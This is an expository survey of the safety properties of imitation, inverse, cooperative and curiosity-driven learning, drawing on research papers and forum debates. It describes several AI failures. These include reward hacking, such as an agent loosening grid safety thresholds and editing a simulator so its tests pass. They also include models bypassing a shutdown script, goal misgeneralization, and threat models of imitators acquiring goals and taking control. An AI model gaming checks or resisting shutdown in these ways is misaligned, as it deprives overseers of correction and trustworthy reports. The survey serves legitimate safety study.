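# Safety properties of imitation, inverse, cooperative and curiosity-driven learning

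## What does each way of learning tell a machine to aim at?

In reinforcement learning, a machine acts and receives a numerical score, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Most arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous concern machines of this kind, which pursue the highest score they can get. Other ways of training replace the score or change where it comes from. A machine can copy people, infer their goals from their behaviour, help them while unsure of their goals, or seek out what it cannot yet predict. It can also train against an opponent, or train so broadly that it can take on tasks it has never seen. Some researchers expect several of these methods to be safer than maximising a score. To judge whether they are right, we first need to know what each method optimises.

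The *state* is the machine's situation at a given moment, and an *action* is one of the things it can do there. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function* is a rule that scores states or actions with a number. The *return* is the sum of these scores over time, usually with later scores counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

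The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, describes a cleaning robot that earns reward for the dirt it collects, and so learns to dump the dirt and collect it again. As an invented example, suppose a room holds three units of dirt, the robot earns 1 for each unit it picks up, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. A robot that picks up all three and then stops has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A robot that then keeps tipping one unit back onto the floor and picking it up again, for ever, adds $0.9^4 + 0.9^6 + \dots$, about 3.45, for a total of 6.16. Training therefore favours the robot that keeps dirtying the floor, even though the reward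 function matches the owner's wishes until the third unit is in the bin.

### Why a fixed objective worries researchers

The dumping robot has a *fixed objective*, meaning a reward function that is set before the system acts and that the system maximises without allowing for the chance that the function is wrong. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls this the standard model of AI. He thinks it is unworkable outside artificial settings such as a chessboard, because people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly. Developers can write a fixed objective by hand, or learn one from human judgements and then freeze it.

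In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a true reward and its stand-in, the proxy, "hackable" if some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true one. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen is not hackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0. Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies may choose at random in any proportion, every pair is hackable unless the two reward functions rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action, and for any other pair of reward functions,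 some small shift in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. The definition is strict, since a pair counts as hackable if any harmful improvement exists, even though training may never find it.

Two other results concern how bad the harm can get. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with limited resources in which a person cares about many attributes but the proxy includes only some of them. They give the exact conditions under which optimising such a proxy indefinitely drives the person's utility arbitrarily low. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider objectives that score only outcomes, not how the system reaches them. In one example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds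 that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer can patch either exploit after noticing it, but cannot list every exploit in advance.

Marklund and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the information about the designer's preferences that a reward function must contain if a very capable system is to stay above a safety threshold. The bound multiplies two quantities. One grows with the number of bits needed to identify a single safe outcome. The other is 1 divided by the chance that a capable system could bring about the most reachable outcome if it tried. If that chance is one in a million, the bound grows a millionfold, because any particular safe outcome will probably be unavailable and the reward function must identify safe alternatives as well. The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning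 that one is terrible gives no information about similar ones. Grouping similar outcomes need not weaken the bound much, but human preferences have more structure than such grouping captures, and it is still unknown how much that structure would reduce the information a designer has to supply.

Language models already exploit milder errors. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often models with access to tools game an evaluation instead of doing the task. It compares two related models, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives their rates as 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version that had gone through further reinforcement learning. The comparison covers only one family of models, which is now old. Models can also behave this way without training on the flawed reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put frontier models into simple grid worlds without any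 practice there, and they scored well on the visible reward but poorly on a hidden safety objective.

A fixed objective also gives a machine reason to resist correction. If the owner switches the dumping robot off after the third pickup, the robot loses the 3.45 of return still to come. Even without an instinct for survival, it can therefore increase its return by keeping the owner from the switch, provided that doing so loses it less than 3.45. Russell expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to defend itself against interference for this reason, and also to acquire resources. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, add that making near-maximal long-term reward almost certain requires extensive control over threats to the machine, including people.

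Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the argument needs premises that its users don't supply. A system may have several goals, and some of them, such as respect for human preferences, may count against staying on. Many goals would also suffer in a catastrophe, so a system that resists shutdown in ordinary cases might not resist in disastrous ones. This is a fair objection to predictions about AI systems in general, but it is less reassuring about a system with a single fixed reward that leaves out the owner's wishes, such as the dumping robot.

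The experimental evidence is limited. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, bypassed the script between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow shutdown cut this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Since the models had been told to finish the problems, much of this looks like confusion about which instruction took priority.

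### What training rewards and what the system learns

The *learned goal* is the goal a trained system actually pursues. It can differ from the reward function, which we have so far treated as the machine's goal, even when the designer got the reward exactly right. This is because training keeps whatever policy scored well in the situations that came up, and many different policies may have scored equally well there.

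*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in the video game CoinRun. The agent (the system that acts) starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin on the way. Unlike the dumping robot, which gets a high score by unwanted means, the CoinRun agent did badly on the reward it was trained on because it was competently pursuing something else.

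Exactly what the agent was pursuing is less clear. It had two parts: an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates the return still to come. The critic's estimate was highest at the end of the level, and a coin made no discernible difference to it. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Training with one reward function had given the actor a goal something like "go right" and the critic something like "be at the wall", and neither had learned "get the coin".

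A test that only counted coins could have missed this, because an agent heading right often runs into the coin by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training picked up the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the learned goal by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Both remedies require the designer to know which two things training has confounded.

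Later work suggests that the whole training history matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Most were trained on one target and then on another. The agents were then offered pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked.

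A system trained without a reward may therefore still have a goal, and the only way to find out is to examine its behaviour or its internals. The same caution applies to the theorem about outcome-based objectives. As Marklund and colleagues point out, developers often stop training early and deploy a system with frozen parameters. Such a system is not explicitly maximising anything, and it is an open question whether it acts as if it were.

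### Six ways of learning

*Imitation learning* trains an imitator to act as a demonstrator would. Its simplest form is behavioural cloning. *Learning from imitation*, a textbook chapter, uses the example of recording what a driver saw and did, then fitting a model that predicts the driver's action from the sensor readings. The objective scores how closely the imitator's actions match the demonstrator's, whatever their outcome. This removes the incentive to look for strange ways to get a high score, but it also removes most of the prospect of doing better than the demonstrator.

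A common measure of the mismatch is the *KL divergence*, which compares two probability distributions. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\beta$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)},$$

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. Always choosing an option that the reference policy picks one time in eight costs log 8, about 2.1 nats. The order of the two policies matters. With the reference first, the same comparison gives infinity, because the new policy never does what the reference does seven times in eight. Training an imitator keeps the divergence small with the demonstrator first, as Cohen and colleagues stress. That punishes the imitator severely for ruling out things the demonstrator does, and only lightly for leaving a little probability on things the demonstrator would never do. (How small copying errors build up over time is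 a separate matter.)

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour it observes, usually by assuming that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train a machine to maximise that reward. In *cooperative* inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell calls an assistance game, the person and the machine share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The machine starts from a *prior*, its probabilities before it has seen any evidence, and updates them to a *posterior* as the person acts. Suppose its prior is 0.5 that its owner wants tea rather than coffee. The owner then reaches for the kettle, which tea drinkers in that kitchen do four times as often as coffee drinkers, so the posterior for tea rises to 0.8. Because the machine keeps getting evidence about what the person wants while it works, it might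 let someone switch it off.

A *curiosity-driven* learner computes its own reward, called an intrinsic reward, for instance from how surprising an observation is. *Adversarial training* trains the learner against an opponent that searches for its failures or tries to distinguish its output from real examples. A *zero-shot* learner must perform a task, or work with a partner, that it did not encounter in training.

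| Way of learning | Training signal | What training optimises | Where human wishes enter | Is the objective fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Records of a demonstrator's actions | Match with the demonstrator's choices | Choice of demonstrator and of records | Yes, but it scores actions and not outcomes |
| Inverse | A demonstrator's behaviour | Fit of a reward function to the behaviour, then return under it | The behaviour, read through an assumption about how rational it is | Open during inference; fixed if inference stops before the system acts |
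| Cooperative | What the person does during the shared task | Expected return under the person's reward function, given the current posterior | Throughout operation | The true reward is fixed but unknown; the machine's estimate moves |
| Curiosity-driven | Surprise or learning progress, which the system computes itself | Intrinsic return | Nowhere, unless designers add a task or limits | The rule is fixed; what scores well changes as the system learns |
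| Adversarial | An opponent's attacks or verdicts | Performance against that opponent | The definition of failure, or the real examples | The standard is usually fixed; the opponent changes |
| Zero-shot | Many tasks or partners, but not the eventual one | Performance across the training set | Choice of training tasks, and the request at the time of use | Fixed in training; the particular goal may arrive at use |

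One system can combine several rows. Generative adversarial imitation learning, for example, trains an imitator against an opponent that is trained to distinguish it from the demonstrator. A typical language model first learns to predict human writing, which is imitation, and then goes through reinforcement learning with a penalty for its KL divergence from the earlier model. The penalty limits how far the system can optimize a flawed reward. Marklund and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, some combination of proxy and penalty strength does better than acting with no information, however little information the designer supplies. The proof doesn't show how to find that combination.

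### Four meanings of "safe"

Researchers call a method safe for at least four different reasons. One is that the system does not exploit a wrong objective, which is where the dumping robot fails. Another is that it accepts correction, a property often called corrigibility. Thorstad defines the shutdown part of corrigibility: the system shuts down on request, does not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the competence clause, a machine that did nothing would qualify. Nate Soares and colleagues gave a broader definition in 2015, which also rules out deceiving the programmers and requires the system to tend to repair broken safety measures.

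A system may also be safe in the sense that it does no irreversible harm while learning. Trial and error involves mistakes, and a flawless final policy does not undo the damage if the robot burned down a house during training. Finally, a system may be safe in the sense that it behaves soundly in new situations. The CoinRun agent did not, although it exploited no error in its reward. Nobody tested whether it would have accepted correction. The dumping robot, by contrast, may behave just as predictably in new rooms as in old ones and still dump dirt in every room.

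## How far can an imitator drift from the behaviour it copies?

An imitator has no reward to exploit, so the case for its safety depends on how closely it follows the demonstrator. Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the demonstrator's recorded actions, usually by minimising the *log loss*, the sum of $\log(1/\pi(a\mid s))$ over every recorded pair of state $s$ and action $a$. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model's next-word prediction as behavioural cloning in which the state is the text so far.

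A cloned policy learns from the states the demonstrator visited, but it has to act in the states its own actions lead to. For example, if the demonstrator is a driver who never strays onto the verge, the demonstrations don't show how to get back onto the road.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a run lasts $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and that the clone picks the wrong action in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states the demonstrator visits. Until its first mistake, the clone is where the demonstrator would have been. The chance that it makes any mistake during the run is therefore at most $T\varepsilon$. After that it may be in unfamiliar states until the end, losing up to 1 per step, or $T$ in all. Multiplying the two gives

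$$J(\text{clone}) \le J(\text{demonstrator}) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems really do reach this quadratic growth.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the clone can lose all 100 steps of the run. This happens only if its 1% average error consists of one certain mistake at the first step, from which it can't recover. If the errors are spread evenly and the clone still can't recover, it loses about 37 steps on average. If each mistake affects only the step on which it happens, the clone loses about one. A developer who measures 1% error on held-out demonstrations can't tell which of these cases applies.

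Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects corrections in the learner's own states. The demonstrator first performs the task, and the learner trains on the record. The learner then acts, while the demonstrator labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken. The developers add these labels to the earlier data, retrain on all of it and repeat. Suppose the resulting policy has error rate $\varepsilon$ on the states it reaches by itself, and that one wrong action costs at most $u$ if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. Then

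$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{demonstrator}) + uT\varepsilon.$$

In the example, the extra cost is at most 1 if $u = 1$ and at most 5 if $u = 5$. On a cliff road, $u$ may be as large as $T$, so the guarantee is no better than before. The new error rate may also be higher than the old one, because a single policy now has to fit a wider range of states.

DAgger beat earlier methods at a kart-racing game and at Super Mario Bros. It makes the final policy safer, but the learner has to make mistakes during training before an expert can label the correct actions in the situations that follow. These mistakes were acceptable in both games because the games can restart after a crash.

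### Copying the wrong cause

A clone can also predict the demonstrator well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that sees the light can learn to brake only when it is on, which predicts the recorded braking very well. On the road, the light comes on only if the clone brakes, so the clone never brakes. A clone that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and drives better.

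de Haan and colleagues point to earlier driving experiments by Wang and colleagues, in a near-photorealistic video game, that show the same pattern. One clone saw the car's recent path and one did not. The clone with the history predicted held-out demonstrations better, but it drove about half as far (145 against 269 on the experiment's distance measure) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

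Their own remedy is to train one network that can act on any subset of the inputs, then find out which subset the demonstrator really uses. To do this, they ask the demonstrator about the states where versions of the network using different subsets disagree most. If nobody is available to ask, they can run the versions and compare the rewards each receives, but this requires a reward, and part of the appeal of imitation is learning without one.

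Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call drift "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They trained a small module to correct a large robot model whenever a human operator took over. They proved that if the module can see the large model's intended action, the training problem becomes identical to cloning the operator from scratch, because the module can cancel that action and substitute its own. When they hid the intended action from the module, success at inserting a plug into a real socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3% with two hours of human data. This was better than a version of DAgger trained on operator takeovers.

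### When cloning avoids compounding

The quadratic bound starts from an error rate per step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead bound the chance that the clone departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run. The log loss suits this approach, because the logs of the step probabilities add up to the log of the probability of the whole run. A longer run therefore gives more evidence against a wrong policy. If the clone does depart from the demonstrator, it can lose at most $R$, the range of the total reward. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

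$$\text{expected reward lost} \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner can choose from. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations, $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the clone loses at most 0.14. The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula.

The loss can still depend on the number of steps, $T$, through the other terms. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$, which is still much slower than $T^2$. If the learner needs a separate rule for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ also grows with $T$. When the demonstrator varies their actions at random, the error in general falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of the faster $1/n$. Foster and colleagues also proved that, where one rule covers all steps, no method, including DAgger, can improve on their bound across all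 problems. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the clones worse.

The most demanding condition is that the demonstrator's policy must be one of the candidates. Rohatgi and colleagues studied cases where it isn't, such as a small model imitating a large one. Even if the best available candidate is close to the demonstrator, next-word training can pick one whose error (a squared distance between distributions over whole texts) is larger by a factor proportional to $T$. Any objective that adds up losses step by step has the same limitation, including the ones in DAgger-style methods. A different estimator avoids this growth in principle, but they proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can match it for one simple family of models.

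*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that is too small to represent the demonstrator's policy but can represent how much reward would follow each action if the demonstrator then took over. The paper proves that such a learner can succeed by querying the demonstrator in the states the learner itself reaches, and that recorded demonstrations alone are not enough in general. The paper's method beat both cloning and DAgger in simulated control tasks, most clearly when the learner's network was much smaller than the demonstrator's.

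A clone choosing among a few discrete actions can match the demonstrator exactly. In physical control, actions such as steering angles are continuous, so a clone will almost always be slightly off. By the exact-match standard it is wrong at every step, which makes Foster and colleagues' guarantee of no use here. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such small errors can grow exponentially over $T$ steps, at least as fast as $1.05^T$ up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps that is a factor of about 130. This growth can occur even in a stable system, where the effects of a single disturbance die away.

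The proof uses two possible worlds, each with a demonstrator who keeps that world stable but would destabilise the other. The recordings contain too little data to tell the worlds apart. Applying no control would keep both stable but would copy neither demonstrator well. A clone that imitates closely therefore destabilises one of the worlds. In simulations of such a system, applying no control eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

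The result covers clones whose actions vary smoothly with the state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Predicting several actions at once and carrying them out as a block can avoid the exponential growth. Sufficiently varied demonstrations can also avoid it, as can diffusion policies, which turn random noise into actions in a way that depends on the state. But if disturbances grow by themselves, every method that relies only on recordings fails on some problems. These are worst cases. Errors did not grow with the length of the run for Foster and colleagues' walking robot, which also had continuous actions.

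### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

A bound on average loss is a weak safety guarantee because it allows a rare disaster unless the loss function weights that disaster heavily. Most of these results also assume that the environment can restart. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) drop that assumption and aim to guarantee that events that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely with the imitator in charge.

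1. It starts with a list of models, each a complete guess at the demonstrator's policy, and gives each model $\pi$ a prior weight $w(\pi)$.
2. Each time the demonstrator acts, it raises the weight of the models that predicted the action well and lowers the rest.
3. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number that the developers choose.
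4. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it.
5. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability $\theta$, it asks the demonstrator to act.

Suppose three models have weights 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The imitator keeps the first two and drops the third, because 0.05 is less than a tenth of the total. The first model gives the demonstrator a probability of 0.7 of braking, 0.2 of coasting and 0.1 of accelerating. The second gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The imitator then brakes with probability 0.6, coasts with probability 0.2 and asks for help with the remaining 0.2. It never accelerates unaided, because the second model gives accelerating a probability of 0.

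As long as the true demonstrator is among the models the imitator keeps, the imitator acting alone never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. If the imitator asks for help with probability $\theta$, then counting the steps on which it asks, an action is at most $1+\theta$ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. These factors multiply over a run, so after a hundred steps any given sequence of actions is at most 2.7 times as likely if $\theta = 0.01$, but the bound rises to about $4\times10^{17}$ if $\theta = 0.5$. The guarantee is therefore weak over long runs unless the imitator comes to ask for help rarely.

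Cohen and colleagues proved that it does. Writing $w^*$ for the prior weight on the true demonstrator and $|A|$ for the number of actions, they showed that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w^*}+12\right).$$

Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking must fall towards zero, but the total number of questions can still be infinite. For instance, if $\theta_t$ fell as $1/\sqrt{t}$, the sum of its cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask roughly 2,000 questions in the first million steps. A second theorem gives a probability of at least $1-\alpha/w^*$ that the true demonstrator stays among the kept models forever.

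The main safety theorem concerns a bad event that would happen within $t$ steps with probability $p$ if the demonstrator acted throughout. It assumes that the world responds in the same way to an action whoever chose it. Writing $s$ for the right-hand side of the previous bound, the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model stays on the kept list is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\log\log\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}.$$

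The bound falls to zero as $p$ does, but very slowly. Even with the generous figures of two actions, a prior weight of one half on the truth, $\alpha = 0.05$ and a single step, the bound is below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability below about $10^{-43}$. The true model may also drop off the list, with probability up to $\alpha/w^*$ (10% here), in which case the guarantee no longer holds. Lowering $\alpha$ reduces that probability but makes $s$ much larger. The theorem shows that this kind of safety is possible without restarts, but it does not establish that any realistic system is safe.

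The algorithm did much better than its bounds in a toy example. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by making four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. A client leaves once their recommendations fit some other pattern of tastes 100 times better than their own. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent and used $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the agent for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients made requests on only about three in eight steps, so the agent handled roughly 4% of the requests and the imitator handled the rest.

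The example was easy because the true agent was on the list by construction and the models were simple enough to update exactly with little computation. If the models start with equal weights, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubed query probabilities is around $10^{50}$, which is too large to explain why the imitator asked so rarely.

### What the guarantee assumes

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings no model on the list will match the demonstrator exactly. This is more serious than a loose bound, because the imitator asks for help only when its models' predictions differ. Suppose a driver slows down near schools, but none of the models can represent a school. All of them may predict that the driver will pass at full speed, and the imitator will do so without asking for help. It is unknown whether a list containing a close approximation to the demonstrator would be good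 enough.

Cohen and colleagues recommend setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below $w^*$, but the developers don't know $w^*$, and the paper gives no general way to estimate it. If $\alpha$ is set in proportion to $w^*$, the bound on querying grows as the fourth power of $1/w^*$.

Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a hard case in reply to *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a forum post presenting the result. Suppose $N$ equally weighted models face $N$ important decisions, and at each decision they disagree in a way that gives no clue which side is right. The imitator then has to ask $N$ times, which equals $1/w^*$. Cohen thought this situation "pretty preposterous" in practice, since most wrong models would fail early and each answer would eliminate a large share of them. Christiano responded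 that a safety argument relying on this would need its own theorem. The dispute matters most for models that predict well until an error would serve some goal of their own.

Exact computation is also infeasible, because the list could in principle contain every program that runs fast enough, and nobody could run them all. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano observed that efficient learning methods are likely to run a single hypothesis most of the time. Ordinary training, for instance, produces one neural network, so there is no second hypothesis whose predictions could differ from it.

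### Practical ways of asking for help

One approximation is to train several networks and measure how much they differ. *CubeDAgger* (2025) builds on EnsembleDAgger, which averages the actions proposed by several policies. It treats the situation as safe if the average is close to the demonstrator's action and the policies' standard deviation is below a threshold. A small ensemble takes little compute to run, but this method averages across policies instead of taking the minimum. If only one policy in ten detects a danger, its proposed action may barely change the average or the standard deviation. Networks trained on the same recordings may also miss the same dangers.

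Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, avoid the list of models. Their agent asks a mentor for help when its current state is too far from the states it already has information about. Their starting example is a world with two untried actions, one leading to permanent high reward and the other to permanent low reward. No agent can be guaranteed to choose correctly there without outside help. They prove that when the agent has a mentor, both its shortfall in total reward and its number of questions grow more slowly than the length of the run, even when some mistakes are irreversible and the agent never visits the same state twice.

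This replaces the assumption about the list of models with the assumption that what is right in one state is a good guide to what is right in nearby states. Someone has to supply a measure of distance for which that is true. A pedestrian stepping into the road changes only a few pixels in a camera image, so the scene would count as familiar under a measure based on pixels. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of dimensions in a state, $n$, increases, because the bound on the shortfall grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With only ten dimensions, making a run a million times longer reduces the bound on the average shortfall per step by less than half.

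Developers could instead let a language model decide when to ask for help, but current models judge this unreliably. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) tested whether models consult an expert when doing so loses them points. At the highest penalty, asking was certain to lower the score, yet at least 16 of 46 models asked more than half the time. Confidence had some influence. When there was no penalty, models asked for help on 38% to 98% of the questions they were least sure about, and on 0% to 52% of those they were most sure about. Needless questions are safe until they wear out the people answering them. Four models also made the opposite error, asking slightly less often when told that the expert was more accurate.

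## Could a machine trained to copy people acquire goals of its own?

Imitation training might produce a system with a learned goal of its own, which copies people only as long as copying serves that goal. This would be more worrying than a clone that drifts off the road by mistake. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitators would very probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six arguments to the contrary.

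Their own argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell apart from one. Training penalises differences between the imitator and the people it copies, so an advanced imitator is unlikely to keep such an obvious one.

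A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with the conclusion of Cohen and Hutter's paper but not with this reasoning. The reader argued that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so history is weak evidence of what people would do if they could. The reader would have been surprised if fewer than one person in ten wanted to acquire $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance. Another reader replied that most people stop taking risks for more wealth long before that point, that people usually gain power gradually, and that hardly anyone who gained it would want everyone else dead.

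The objection is right about history, but an imitator copies people's limits as well as their wishes. If nobody can write a workable plan for taking over the world, a system that writes what a person would write won't produce one either. This argument is weaker when the imitator's situation has no human precedent. A million copies of one office worker, running day and night at many times human speed, could do things that no office worker can, and no recording shows how an office worker would behave in that situation. Safety then depends on the imitation staying accurate far outside its training data.

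Training also penalises rare departures only lightly. Suppose that at every step an imitator gives a probability of 0.001 to some act the demonstrator would never perform. This adds only about 0.001 nats per step to its loss, but over 1,000 steps it has a 63% chance of performing the act at least once. A takeover, however, would require a long series of actions that all serve the same end. If 100 such actions each had an independent probability of 0.001, the probability of the whole series would be $10^{-300}$, so something in the imitator would have to choose the actions together. Most of the six arguments therefore describe a *subagent*, a part of the imitator that pursues a goal and comes to control the output.

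### Learning to plan without human limits

People plan, so a flexible model that copies their decisions well will probably learn to plan in some way. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries that it may learn the wrong kind of planning. If training favours simple explanations, the model should learn a good approximation of human planning, but probably not an exact copy. A person might plan only a certain distance ahead, or want only a limited amount of anything, while the model learns to plan without those limits. Such a model could have reason to gather resources and protect itself. Krueger presents this only as a possibility, and allows that small errors may be harmless and that designers could deliberately restrict the model to solutions that don't resemble planning.

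Cohen and Hutter answer a stronger version, which they call the simplicity of optimality argument. The argument is that "accomplish X optimally" is often simpler than "accomplish X as a human would", so at some point the imitator will see human actions that the simpler idea describes best. It will then pursue X optimally in similar situations, which typically means taking control of humanity to ensure X.

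They reply that the data rule this out. If acting optimally includes seizing the world's resources just to be sure, nobody has ever done it, and even the most painstaking human work looks nothing like it. People may have happened to choose exactly what an optimal planner would in a few contexts, but the imitator's model also has to fit the rest of the data. A model in which people are perfect planners in a few contexts and human in the rest is more complicated than one in which they are always human.

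Evidence of this kind can quickly overcome a preference for simplicity. Suppose a planner without limits starts with 1,000 times the prior weight of a human-like one. It gives each of the demonstrator's actual choices a probability of 0.5, while the human-like model gives each 0.9. Every decision shifts the odds toward the human-like model by a factor of 1.8, so after twelve decisions it is more probable than the planner without limits.

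This works only where the two models predict different choices. Someone saving for retirement and a planner concerned with the next thousand years may both put money aside every month. If the recordings contain only such cases, more of them won't distinguish the two models, just as the CoinRun agent's training never separated the coin from the right-hand wall. Cohen and Hutter's reply is convincing for a perfect planner, which would have acted differently from people in many ordinary situations. It is less convincing as an answer to Krueger's original worry, because a nearly human planner might act differently from people mainly when it has opportunities that nobody in the data had.

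A network might also learn to plan in general before it learns the limits on human planning, and be dangerous in between. Responding to a similar suggestion, Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced learning algorithm will probably make a small change to the model if that change would explain the data better. In ordinary behavioural cloning the delay may do no harm, because developers compare the network's predictions with recorded human behaviour and don't carry them out. It would matter if training stopped too early, or if the system acted in the world while it was still learning.

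### Reasoning inside the predictor

In a 2023 tweet that Cohen and Hutter cite, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate a person doing means-end reasoning (working out how to reach a goal) must be able to do such reasoning itself. Cohen and Hutter add that this would become dangerous if the reasoning subroutine found that gaining control over humans was the best way to achieve its ends, and then took control.

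They first reply that predicting people requires only human means-end reasoning, which is fairly good but a bit lazy. Their more basic reply is that a reasoning subroutine has no goal until it is given one. It takes a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do, and returns a plan. Suppose an imitator is predicting a manager who wants to get computers built and can send emails and draw on a bank account. The subroutine works out which emails the manager should send, but this only stores some values in memory, without sending any emails or getting any computers built.

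The subroutine's own output could carry out a dangerous plan only if the subroutine were given a different problem, in which the available actions are writing values into the computer's memory and the model covers how those values affect the outside world. Predicting the manager never requires solving this problem, because the manager doesn't face it.

The reply works well for a system that only predicts. But once developers connect the imitator to a real mailbox, it sends real emails, and the simulated manager's plan has real effects. Safety then depends on whose goal the plan serves. If the goal is the manager's, the imitator is about as dangerous as the manager would be with the same mailbox. Yudkowsky doesn't explain in his tweet why the goal would be anyone else's.

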